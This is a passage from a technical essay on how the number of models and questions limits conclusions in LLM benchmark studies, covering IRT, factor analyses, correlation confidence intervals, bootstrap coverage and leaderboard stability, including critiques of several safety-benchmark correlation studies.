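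A question with high discrimination is very informative, but only over a narrow range of ability. For a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty, a question with a discrimination of 5 provides 6.25 units of information, 11 times as much as one with a discrimination of 1.5. For a model one logit stronger, it provides only 0.17 units, half as much as the other question.

The information from the HLE questions peaked at an ability of −0.35, close to most of the models, and fell sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. Sharma and colleagues warn that these questions may separate the strongest models poorly, and that the problem will grow as models improve.

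The decline probably comes partly from the sample. A question gets a high discrimination when it separates the models that took the test, and there were hardly any models above 0 to separate. The curve also leaves out the 85 questions that every model failed, which could be among the most useful for measuring stronger models. With 29 models, we can't tell whether the subset lacks good hard questions or the sample lacks the strong models needed to identify them.

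The engineering questions were the hardest, and 69% of their information was at abilities above 0, compared with 41% for mathematics. But there were only 18 of them, and the difficulty of each was estimated from the few models that answered it correctly.

### Models with nearly perfect safety scores

Many models score close to the maximum on safety benchmarks, so precision at the top matters there too. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six of these benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, which contains 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people, 67 of the 77 models gave a safe response more than 95% of the time. The estimated abilities of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT can distinguish models with similar plain scores, such as 0.957 and 0.999.

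The models at the two ends of this range differ by more than error, but the raw scores show this without IRT. A score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses in 1,000, and a score of 0.999 means one. The gap between the scores is more than six times its standard error. IRT mostly stretches the scale, since the two scores are already 3.8 units apart in log-odds.

The study's formula for the standard error of an ability is

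SE = 1 / √(1 + Σ a²P(1 − P))

where the 1 under the root comes from a standard normal prior on ability. If the discriminations are around 1, this gives roughly 0.35 for the model with one unsafe response and at least 0.15 for the model with 43. The range of 4.87 is therefore more than ten times its error. But 67 models in that range are only 0.07 apart on average, so the order of close neighbors is mostly noise.

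The size of the range also depends on the prior, under which an ability of 6 is six standard deviations above average and therefore almost impossible. By a rough calculation with the same assumptions, doubling the prior's standard deviation to 2 would raise the highest ability from 6.06 to about 7.0 and leave the lowest almost unchanged. For a model with no unsafe responses, the estimate would be infinite without the prior.

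The formula leaves out two other sources of error. It treats the difficulties and discriminations as known, although most of these dialogues probably drew unsafe responses from only a few of the 77 models. It also assumes that the other language model used to judge safety made no mistakes. If this judge wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe responses, it would add about two unsafe responses to every model's count, more than the total for a model with a score of 0.999.

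Spagliardi and colleagues also used the calibrations to choose shorter tests. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated on the rest, and checked whether a short test ranked those ten in the same order as the full benchmark. Two of the benchmarks had results from only 29 models, which left 19 for calibration.

SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions. With just over 3,000 questions, random selection gave a rank correlation of 0.97 with the full benchmark, while adaptive selection by item response theory (IRT) gave 0.82. On AIR-Bench 2024, which had 82 models, six adaptively selected questions gave a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones.

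The two benchmarks differ in other ways, and the adaptive test kept a small advantage on the other benchmark with 29 models. Still, poor calibration would produce this kind of failure, because the adaptive test favors questions with the highest estimated discrimination, and with 19 models many of those estimates are high by luck.

### How many abilities other studies find

Researchers have also looked for separate abilities by analyzing total test scores, which avoids having to correlate hundreds of individual questions. The number of models still limits what they can find.

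An early factor analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), also used 29 models. It found three factors behind performance on 27 tasks, which it called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, and it advised caution because the sample was small. The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70, when values above 0.95 usually count as acceptable. The correlation between reasoning and language modeling had a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.53.

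Their published factor scores show how much a result can depend on a few models. On reasoning, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the reasoning factor in this sample is largely the difference between two closely related models and the other 27. A Bayesian analysis found similar factors, but it used the same 29 models and so couldn't show whether a different set would give the same result.

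A secondary dimension can also reflect a single developer's models in larger collections of results. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension dominates the scores on 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI calls what remains "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 entries from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, which left 591. All 12 tests correlated positively with each other, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. A general factor, meaning one ability that affects every test, explained 66% of the variance.

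Even with 591 models, the rest of the structure was uncertain. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities below the general one, but fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor alone fitted the data poorly. They accepted a version that added to the general factor one factor for knowledge and reading, and three correlations between pairs of tests. They chose this version after seeing the data, so it would need to be confirmed on other models.

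Safety benchmarks look less uniform. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They interpreted the three factors as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context.

The analysis did not settle whether there are two factors or three. The CFI supported three. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size, supported three in one version and two in another. In a direct fit to the 5,055 individual questions, the BIC supported two factors, but predictions for held-out models improved substantially with a third factor and a little further with a fourth.

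The evidence for at least two factors is much stronger, since refusal strictness and truthfulness correlated at only 0.01. With 134 models, the textbook 95% interval for that correlation is −0.16 to 0.18. The third factor is harder to establish as a separate ability because it correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness and depended mainly on two benchmarks.

Two other studies are closer to the single-ability result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzes 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes 96 model configurations on 12. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times.

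| Study | Models | Scores analyzed | Factors found | Variance explained by one factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 3 | not comparable |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 1 | 79% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 2 or 3 | 47% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 | 75% |
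| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | general factor and 1 narrower one | 66% |

The number of factors does not rise steadily with the number of models. The choice of tests and the rule for counting factors seem to matter at least as much. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), for instance, one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allows up to three.

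Parallel analysis is also poor at detecting small factors next to a dominant one. In Zhu's data, each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variance, and the first component accounts for 9.5 of the 12 units. To count, a second component would have to exceed its counterpart in random data, which is larger than 1 unit, so it would need more than 40% of the remaining 2.5 units. Finding a single factor is therefore weak evidence against weaker ones. The simulations by Sharma and colleagues handle this better because their null distribution already includes a strong general ability.

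Zhu's results show that some of the remaining variation is not noise. He predicted each of four benchmarks of economically useful work from the other 11 benchmarks, using either one factor or three. With linear methods, three factors gave the smaller error, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. But one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. The interval may also be too narrow, because configurations of the same model are not independent.

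With more than 4,000 models, Hardy and colleagues could run the confirmatory analysis that was impossible with 29. Fitting all the questions at once was infeasible, so they used repeated samples of them. They compared six structures and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone.

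The general factor also looks stronger when the models differ more widely. It largely tracked model size in Kearns's data, and release date explained half of its variation in Zhu's. The 29 models tested on the HLE questions ranged from open models with seven billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.7, a range wide enough to produce a strong general factor on almost any benchmark. Among a dozen frontier models of similar size and date, differences between subjects might be larger relative to differences in general ability, but an analyst would have even less power to detect them.

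## Studies of whether benchmarks agree, computed over few models

Researchers who introduce a new benchmark often draw conclusions from only one or two correlations, without a factor analysis. If models' scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with their scores on a trusted one, they conclude that the new benchmark is valid or can replace a more expensive one, and if the correlation is weak, that it measures something new. Psychometricians call strong agreement between tests of the same ability convergent validity. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) look for failures of convergent validity, where benchmarks for the same capability rank models differently.

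These are conclusions about benchmarks, but the sample size behind them is the number of models that took both tests.

### The interval around a correlation

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the sampling error of a high correlation is lopsided and a plain plus-or-minus interval doesn't suit it. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale until the errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

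With N independent models, the Fisher transformation of a correlation, z, has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3). For a correlation of 0.8 across 12 models, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.33. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.45 to 1.75, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.42 and 0.94. The new benchmark would look mostly distinct at the low end of that range and redundant at the high end, so 12 models are too few to tell which it is.

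| Models | Observed 0 | Observed 0.5 | Observed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −0.41 to 0.91 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| 12 | −0.57 to 0.57 | −0.10 to 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 26 | −0.39 to 0.39 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| 50 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Many papers report Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the models' ranks. A common adjustment for it multiplies the standard error by √(1 + r²/2). For a correlation of 0.8 over 12 models, this widens the confidence interval to 0.33 to 0.95. The interval also widens when models are related. If the 12 models form four families of three, and scores correlate at 0.5 within families on both benchmarks, they provide about as much information as 8 independent models. Without the Spearman adjustment, the interval is then 0.22 to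 0.96.

A small set of models is enough when the correlation is close to 1. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares shortened versions of three document-retrieval benchmarks with the full versions, on 18 to 24 models. The bootstrap intervals for the three rank correlations start at 0.88 or higher. About 20 models can therefore be enough to check whether a short test reproduces a long one, but usually not to check whether two different benchmarks overlap.

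### BenchBench and the choice of models

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call this kind of comparison benchmark agreement testing. They studied how much its results depend on choices that most papers make without explanation, and released BenchBench, a software package for it. Their data covered more than 200 models and ran up to January 2024. They give the number of benchmarks as over 50 in the abstract, but as over 40 in the description of the data and in the version listed at the NeurIPS conference, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*.

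These studies mostly measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.6 means the benchmarks agree on 80% of the pairs.

The choice of comparison benchmark made a large difference to measured agreement. Over 20 randomly chosen models, the instruction-following test AlpacaEval 2 had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a conversation test meant to measure similar abilities. Part of this gap may be noise, since the approximate 95% intervals with 20 models, 0.68 to 0.90 and 0.31 to 0.75, overlap.

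To isolate the effect of the number of models, Perlitz and colleagues drew random subsets of different sizes and recomputed tau for each. The standard deviation of tau approached 0.25 for the smallest subsets. Tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models used. Tau varied less across larger subsets, but partly because those subsets shared more models, so the experiment overstates how quickly the noise falls as models are added. If two benchmarks share 20 models, for example, any two subsets of 16 have at least 12 models in common, and tau varies less than half as much across such subsets as it would across fresh sets of 16.

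The researchers also compared random subsets with sets of neighbors in the ranking, such as the models in places 3 to 7. The benchmarks agreed less on neighbors, especially in small sets. The top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks.

### How the range of abilities changes a correlation

Lower agreement among neighbors doesn't require the benchmarks to treat those models differently. It follows from the narrower range. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at r across a broad group of models, and an analyst keeps only a part of the group, in which the standard deviation of scores on the first benchmark is u times as large. If the relationship between the benchmarks is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in that part is

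r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.80 across all models falls to 0.63 among the top half, 0.55 among the top quarter and 0.48 among the top tenth. The correlation falls because the top models' scores are closer together, while the scatter around the regression line stays the same.

A wide range of models instead raises the correlation. A study might test six small old models and six large new ones on two benchmarks whose scores are uncorrelated within each group. If the group means are four within-group standard deviations apart on both benchmarks, the overall correlation is still 0.8. This correlation shows only that both benchmarks can distinguish small old models from large new ones.

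This may explain why Perlitz and colleagues, in the BenchBench study, found the lowest agreement among middle-ranked models. They suggested that unreliable benchmarks might be a cause. The table compares their figures with the formula's predictions for the top, middle and bottom thirds of a normal distribution, assuming an overall correlation of 0.8.

| Models | Tau predicted from the range alone | Tau observed |
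|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.39 | about 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.20 | under 0.2 |
| Bottom | 0.39 | just under 0.5 |

The middle third of a bell curve covers the narrowest range of scores, so the benchmarks should agree least there. This prediction is rough, because the real tiers may not be thirds and real scores aren't normal, but it is close enough that the low agreement among top models needs no special explanation.

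When two benchmarks rank models differently, the disagreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different the models were. Diddee and colleagues report that models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could drop almost to the bottom on sentence-completion questions about the same religion. The models in their opening example, on programming questions, are all mid-sized, and rankings of such similar models can change a lot even when the benchmarks measure the same ability.

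### What BenchBench recommends

Perlitz and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Compare the new benchmark with an average of several suitable benchmarks, computed from each model's win rate against the others.
2. Judge the result against the agreement that other benchmarks reach with the same average. A benchmark passes if it is no more than one standard deviation below their mean.
3. Use at least 10 models, preferably more, chosen at random from the whole range of sizes and types.
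4. Report agreement at several levels of detail, for example over sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighboring models.

They tested the first three steps by measuring how much the result varied between repetitions. The standard deviation fell from 0.31 to 0.23 with either the averaged reference or the relative threshold alone, to 0.20 with the better choice of models alone, and to 0.10 with all three.

The second step avoids the mistake of applying the same fixed cutoff, such as 0.8, to both tau and Pearson's correlation, as some papers have done. Tau was about 0.2 lower than Pearson's correlation on the same data, and for normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of only 0.59. But if agreement scores follow a normal curve, the relative cutoff will fail about 16% of benchmarks even when all of them measure the same thing and differ only by luck.

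Ten models is also a low minimum. An observed correlation of 0.8 over 10 models has a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.95. The steps make results more consistent, but a tester who follows them with 10 models still can't tell weak agreement from near-perfect agreement.

The fourth step matters most for someone choosing between leading models. A random sample from the whole range gives the highest correlation, but the correlation among the top few models is more relevant to that choice. It is also much noisier because it is computed from fewer models.

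A low correlation can also come from too few questions. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of only about 0.62 to 0.71 between the mathematics competition AIME 2024 and other mathematics benchmarks, and attributes this to the competition's unusual difficulty. But AIME 2024 has just 30 questions, so luck affects its scores more than those of a test with hundreds, which lowers its correlation with other benchmarks. More runs and more questions would reduce the effect of luck.

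### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of correlation in *Safetywashing* to examine whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. If they don't, a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. As each model's capability score, they used the first principal component, the weighted average that captures the most variation, which was 71% here. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability and training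 compute.

They did not report confidence intervals. The intervals below use Fisher's transformation, adjusted for ranks, and assume the 26 models are independent. The last column gives the correlation in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a model a chatbot.

| Safety benchmark | Chat models | 95% interval | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 0.89 | 0.73 to 0.96 | 0.91 |
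| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 | −0.85 to −0.34 | −0.66 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.89 | −0.95 to −0.73 | −0.91 |
| Discrim-Eval (discrimination in decisions) | 0.33 | −0.07 to 0.64 | 0.14 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 | −0.32 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | −0.37 | −0.67 to 0.03 | 0.31 |
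| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.63 to 0.09 | −0.79 |

The strong correlations are well supported. The intervals for QuALITY and TruthfulQA lie entirely above 0.40, and base models gave similar results. The weak correlations are much less certain. Each of their four intervals extends either above 0.40 or below −0.40, and two of the four correlations have the opposite sign among base models. So the data support the claim that some safety benchmarks mostly track capability, but they don't show that any particular bias benchmark is independent of it.

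Some of the differences between chat and base models are probably real, since safety training changes how a model responds to a jailbreak. Ren and colleagues say their analysis generally doesn't change markedly with base models, which is true of the strong correlations in the table but not of the weak ones.

The true intervals should be wider, because the 26 chat models come from only eight developers. Eight of the models are versions of Qwen1.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters.

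The panel's models also varied very widely in ability. This suits the study's main claim, because testing whether benchmark scores rise when developers simply build larger models requires both small and large models. The correlations would be lower among frontier models. If their capability scores varied half as much as the panel's, the TruthfulQA correlation would fall from 0.81 to about 0.57, according to the formula for range restriction.

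Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from a weak correlation. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models use harmful tools under pressure. It reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Arena rating, and concludes that capability is "largely decoupled" from the propensity to act unsafely. With a dozen models, an observed correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.64. Ruling out a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 40 independent models.

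### Correlations that changed as researchers added models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies whether benchmarks for agent safety can substitute for one another. It reports its early correlations alongside later ones from larger panels of models. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behavior in records of agents at work. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

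On the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to involve a trade-off. Models that were better at recognizing harmless behavior on R-Judge were worse on AgentHarm. The trade-off disappeared with 18 models. These are the three correlations that changed most, with intervals from Fisher's transformation adjusted for ranks:

| Correlation between | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
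| Recognizing harmless behavior (R-Judge) and AgentHarm safety | −0.64, 7 models (−0.95 to 0.31) | 0.02, 18 models (−0.45 to 0.48) |
| Recognizing harmless behavior (R-Judge) and MMLU | 0.85, 9 models (0.31 to 0.98) | 0.16, 20 models (−0.31 to 0.56) |
| General knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44, 21 models (−0.74 to 0.01) | −0.16, 40 models (−0.45 to 0.16) |

An interval around the correlation would have shown from the start that the evidence for the trade-off was weak. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate this strongly about as often.

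In the second row, 0.16 lies outside the interval from 0.31 to 0.98. The first nine models were not a random sample of the later 20. The researchers also replaced the developers' published MMLU scores with their own measurements during the project, which may account for part of the change. Selection also tends to inflate the early correlations that attract attention, because researchers are more likely to notice and pursue a correlation of 0.85 than one of 0.2.

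The change in the third row could be due to chance. The correlation was 0.07 among the 19 new models alone, but the interval for the difference in correlation between the original and enlarged panels includes zero, running from −0.25 to 0.78.

Having too few questions probably does not explain why the three safety benchmarks disagree. When each benchmark's questions were randomly split in half, the two halves produced closely matching rankings, and the estimated reliability of each full benchmark was at least 0.96. Each model was run on each benchmark only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

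The strongest result was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, over 19 models and after adjusting for general knowledge. The textbook interval, which treats the models as independent, is 0.33 to 0.90. To allow for related models, the researchers resampled whole developers rather than individual models and got an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, about 40% wider. The analysis left out two models without usable AgentHarm results. If both were very safe on AgentHarm, the interval would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

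### Large collections with many gaps

Collecting published results from many sources gives more models, but few of them have been tested on the same benchmarks. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined records from 30 agent benchmarks, covering 343 models and 745 model-scaffold combinations, to examine whether the benchmarks rank models in one common order.

They converted scores to ranks within each benchmark and looked for the first principal component. Because some benchmarks had very few models, they repeated the analysis under four coverage requirements:

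| Minimum models per benchmark | Models kept | Benchmarks kept | Components needed for 80% of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 169 | 28 | 8 |
| 10 | 166 | 14 | 6 |
| 15 | 162 | 9 | 4 |
| 20 | 162 | 9 | 4 |

The first component explained between 25.0% and 33.5% of the variation, far less than the 66% to 79% in several of the factor analyses of total scores. Krsteski and colleagues concluded that the rankings don't reduce to a single common order.

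But missing data alone could produce this result. When a model had no result on a benchmark, the researchers gave it the average rank. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and each has results for 80 models, but only 20 models have results on both. Filling in the average ranks lowers the correlation to 0.8 × 20/80, or 0.2.

The paper reports 1,063 combinations of an agent and a benchmark across its 30 benchmarks. The matrix of 169 models and 28 benchmarks has 4,732 cells, so at least 77% of them must be gaps filled in with averages. If such gaps were scattered at random, the first component would explain only about 25% of the variance even if all 28 benchmarks ranked every model identically. The strictest requirement reduces the gaps, but at least 41% of the cells are still averages.

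This calculation shows that a small first component is poor evidence that the benchmarks disagree. Changing the coverage requirement can't reveal this problem, because all four versions fill the gaps in the same way. The calculation doesn't show that the benchmarks agree, however, because real gaps are not random, and some benchmarks cover exactly the same models.

In a second analysis, the researchers handled gaps in the data better by fitting a Rasch model to only the individual task results that were available. The model's ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index of general capability across 74 models. The adjusted Fisher interval is 0.74 to 0.90, so the two rankings clearly agree. Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of models, and some probably comes from benchmarks that contribute to both rankings.

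*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* covers 89 benchmarks and 32 models. The correlations between benchmark scores were uniformly high, as one would expect if the models differ widely in ability, so they were little help in identifying which benchmarks overlap. The paper instead describes each benchmark by a set of words and word fragments, chosen because how well a model predicts them in ordinary text also predicts its score on that benchmark.

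This may separate benchmarks better, but it makes the number of models more important. Among 10,000 irrelevant words, the best one would correlate with the scores of 32 models at about 0.6 by chance. Only a test on models that weren't used to choose the words can show which choices were due to chance.

### Redrawing the models

Some of these studies compute bootstrap intervals by repeatedly resampling the models and recomputing the correlation. Studies of leaderboard rankings often resample the questions instead. The percentile interval covers the middle 95% of the recomputed correlations. It needs no formula and works for any statistic, including Kendall's tau or the size of a first principal component.

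With few models, though, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. In the simplest case, a mean over 12 models with normally distributed scores, the bootstrap underestimates the standard error by 4% because it divides the sum of squared deviations by 12, while an unbiased estimate of the variance divides by 11. The percentile interval then extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, but the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error, requires 2.20. Together these errors make the interval 15% too narrow and reduce its coverage from 95% to about 91%.

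| Independent models or families | Percentile interval compared with the t interval | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% narrower | 85% |
| 8 | 22% narrower | 89% |
| 12 | 15% narrower | 91% |
| 30 | 6% narrower | 94% |

The same table applies to a bootstrap that resamples families, if the families are equal in size and the analyst averages their results. An interval from eight developers, such as the one from 0.17 to 0.97 for AgentHarm and jailbreaks, may therefore be too narrow even though it allows for related models. The figures will differ somewhat for a correlation.

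Redrawing also can't produce a disagreement that the original models didn't show. In *Messier*, two ways of scoring the agent benchmark τ²-bench put its seven agents in the same order, a rank correlation of 1.000. Every redraw with at least two different agents gives 1.000 again, so the bootstrap interval has no width. The two methods could still disagree about where an eighth agent ranks. Krsteski and colleagues warn that these correlations describe only the agents they observed.

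One remedy is to compute one result per family and build a t interval from those results, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are families. Economists who have data from only a few states or schools commonly make the same correction. The interval has exactly 95% coverage if the family results are normally distributed, but it can be very wide. It extends 2.36 standard errors on each side with eight families and 4.30 with three. This method works for an average score. A correlation needs several models to compute, so the closest equivalent is Fisher's interval with a reduced number of models.

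The studentized bootstrap estimates the confidence interval's multiplier from the data instead of using 1.96. For each redraw, the analyst divides the change in the result by that redraw's own standard error, then takes the multiplier from the spread of these ratios. This corrects most of the interval's narrowness when there are a dozen or more independent units. It fails with very few families because some redraws contain only one family and have no usable standard error. This happens in one in nine redraws with three families and one in 64 with four.

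Leaving out one family at a time is the easiest check, and it shows whether a result depends on a single developer, but the range of results is not a confidence interval. In the study by Wang and colleagues, InjecAgent and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.33 over 19 models. The correlation stayed negative, between −0.51 and −0.23, whichever developer the researchers left out, but the adjusted Fisher interval runs from −0.69 to 0.16, which includes zero.

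The range is narrow because any two of those results share most of their models. The jackknife corrects for this overlap. With eight families of similar size, its standard error is √7, or about 2.6, times the standard deviation of the eight results. Multiplying that by 2.36, from the t distribution, gives an interval that extends more than six of those standard deviations on each side.

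## How stable leaderboard rankings are when questions are resampled

Resampling the models is appropriate when drawing conclusions about benchmarks. But leaderboard readers mostly want to know which of the listed models is best, so the models are fixed and the uncertainty comes from the questions. A ranking is stable if the same models would finish in the same order on other questions of the same kind. The number of models still affects how many comparisons a ranking involves and how coarsely we measure agreement between two rankings.

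### Half-samples of an 899-item benchmark

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced KINA, a benchmark of 899 ten-option questions from 261 disciplines. Each of 42 models answered every question four times. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 53.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 49.9% and GPT-5.4 with 48.6%.

They drew 1,000 random subsets of the questions at each of three sizes, keeping the mix of disciplines the same. They ranked the top ten models again on each subset and computed Kendall's tau between that ranking and the one from all 899 questions. The last column below is not from the paper.

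| Share of questions drawn | Tau among the top ten | Top model stays first | Noise relative to a new set of 899 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 94% | 100% |
| 70% | 0.93 | 98% | 65% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 100% | 33% |

A subset tends to agree with the full set because the full set includes its questions. If the subset contains a share ρ of the questions, its scores typically differ from the full scores by √(1/ρ − 1) times the full benchmark's standard error. At 50%, this factor is 1, so a half-sample varies about as much as a bootstrap redraw of all 899 questions with replacement. The 70% and 90% subsets vary much less, so their better results are weak evidence that the ranking would hold up on new questions.

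Jin and colleagues conclude that 899 questions are too few to resolve gaps below about 2 points at the 95% level, but their results suggest a higher threshold. If Gemini loses its 3.25-point lead in 6% of half-samples, the standard error of that lead is about 2 points. A tau of 0.89 among these ten scores implies a typical standard error of about 1.5 points. With standard errors of that size, a gap would have to be 3 or 4 points to be significant, and the largest gap between neighbors in the top ten is 3.6. The stability figures come from a preliminary run, so the final ones may differ.

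Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, bootstrapped two search-system leaderboards by redrawing the queries with replacement 1,000 times. On the leaderboard for whole documents, the top system stayed first in 91.2% of redraws. On the one for short passages, it stayed first in 72.7%, and the runner-up came first in 24.2%. They concluded that the document leaderboard is quite stable and that its top system is not there by luck. The evidence for the passage leaderboard is weaker, because its top system lost first place in 27% of redraws, which implies a lead of less than one standard error.

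### Kendall's tau with few models

Kendall's tau is computed over pairs of models, and n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Swapping two neighbors reverses one pair, so it lowers tau by 4/(n(n − 1)). For two unrelated rankings, tau averages zero with a standard deviation of

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

| Models | Pairs | Effect of one swap | Standard deviation for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
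| 5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 42 | 861 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

With five models, Kendall's tau can only change in steps of 0.2. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a tau of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time, so a tau of 0.6 is weak evidence that two benchmarks agree. With 12 models, a tau of 0.4 is less than two standard deviations from zero.

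Tau also gives every pair the same weight, so a swap between the top two models counts the same as one between ninth and tenth. The 0.89 for KINA means that an average of 2.5 of the 45 pairs changed order. Someone choosing a single model would learn more from how often the leader stays first.

### A second benchmark and the long-run ranking

A half-sample can't show directly how well KINA would agree with a second benchmark of the same kind. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables that contain text, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. One is between the rankings from two separate benchmarks. The other is between one benchmark's ranking and the ranking that an unlimited number of similar tables would give.

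Suppose two models have a true gap of Δ, and each model's score on a single table deviates from its long-run average by a typical amount σ. A benchmark of J tables orders them correctly with probability

p = Φ(Δ√J / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The benchmark disagrees with the long-run order with probability 1 − p. Two separate benchmarks disagree with each other when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 90%, these figures are 10% and 18%. For very close models the two are almost equal, and for clearly separated ones the second is twice the first. Over a whole ranking, the ratio was about √2 in this benchmark.

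The researchers ranked 445 machine-learning pipelines on two separate halves of the benchmark, with 54 tables each, and the two rankings had an average tau of 0.86. They extrapolated that rankings from two benchmarks of 108 tables would have a tau of 0.90 with each other and 0.93 with the long-run ranking.

KINA's ranking should agree with the long-run ranking at a tau of about 0.89, estimated from half-samples, which have the right amount of noise for this comparison. By the same √2 ratio, the ranking from a second set of 899 questions would agree with the ranking from the first at about 0.84. Both figures are probably a little too high, because they treat the observed gaps between models as the true ones, and luck tends to spread scores apart.

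Resampling assumes that the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. *STRABLE* compared rankings on the third of its tables with the fewest words per cell to rankings on the third with the most, and tau was only about 0.09. Resampling the whole collection would not have revealed this disagreement.

The unit of resampling should match the kind of new material the ranking has to hold for. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating every answer as a separate unit gave 570,000 units per model and made all 15 ranks look certain. With the 57 subjects as units, many of the ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth.

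The subject-level analysis is the right one for predicting how the models would rank on new subjects. For their ranking on the existing subjects, the right method is to resample questions within each subject. Treating all 570,000 answers as independent is wrong in either case, because it counts 100 wordings of one question as 100 separate questions. Individual subjects separated the models poorly. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three.

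### Arena and the Bradley–Terry score

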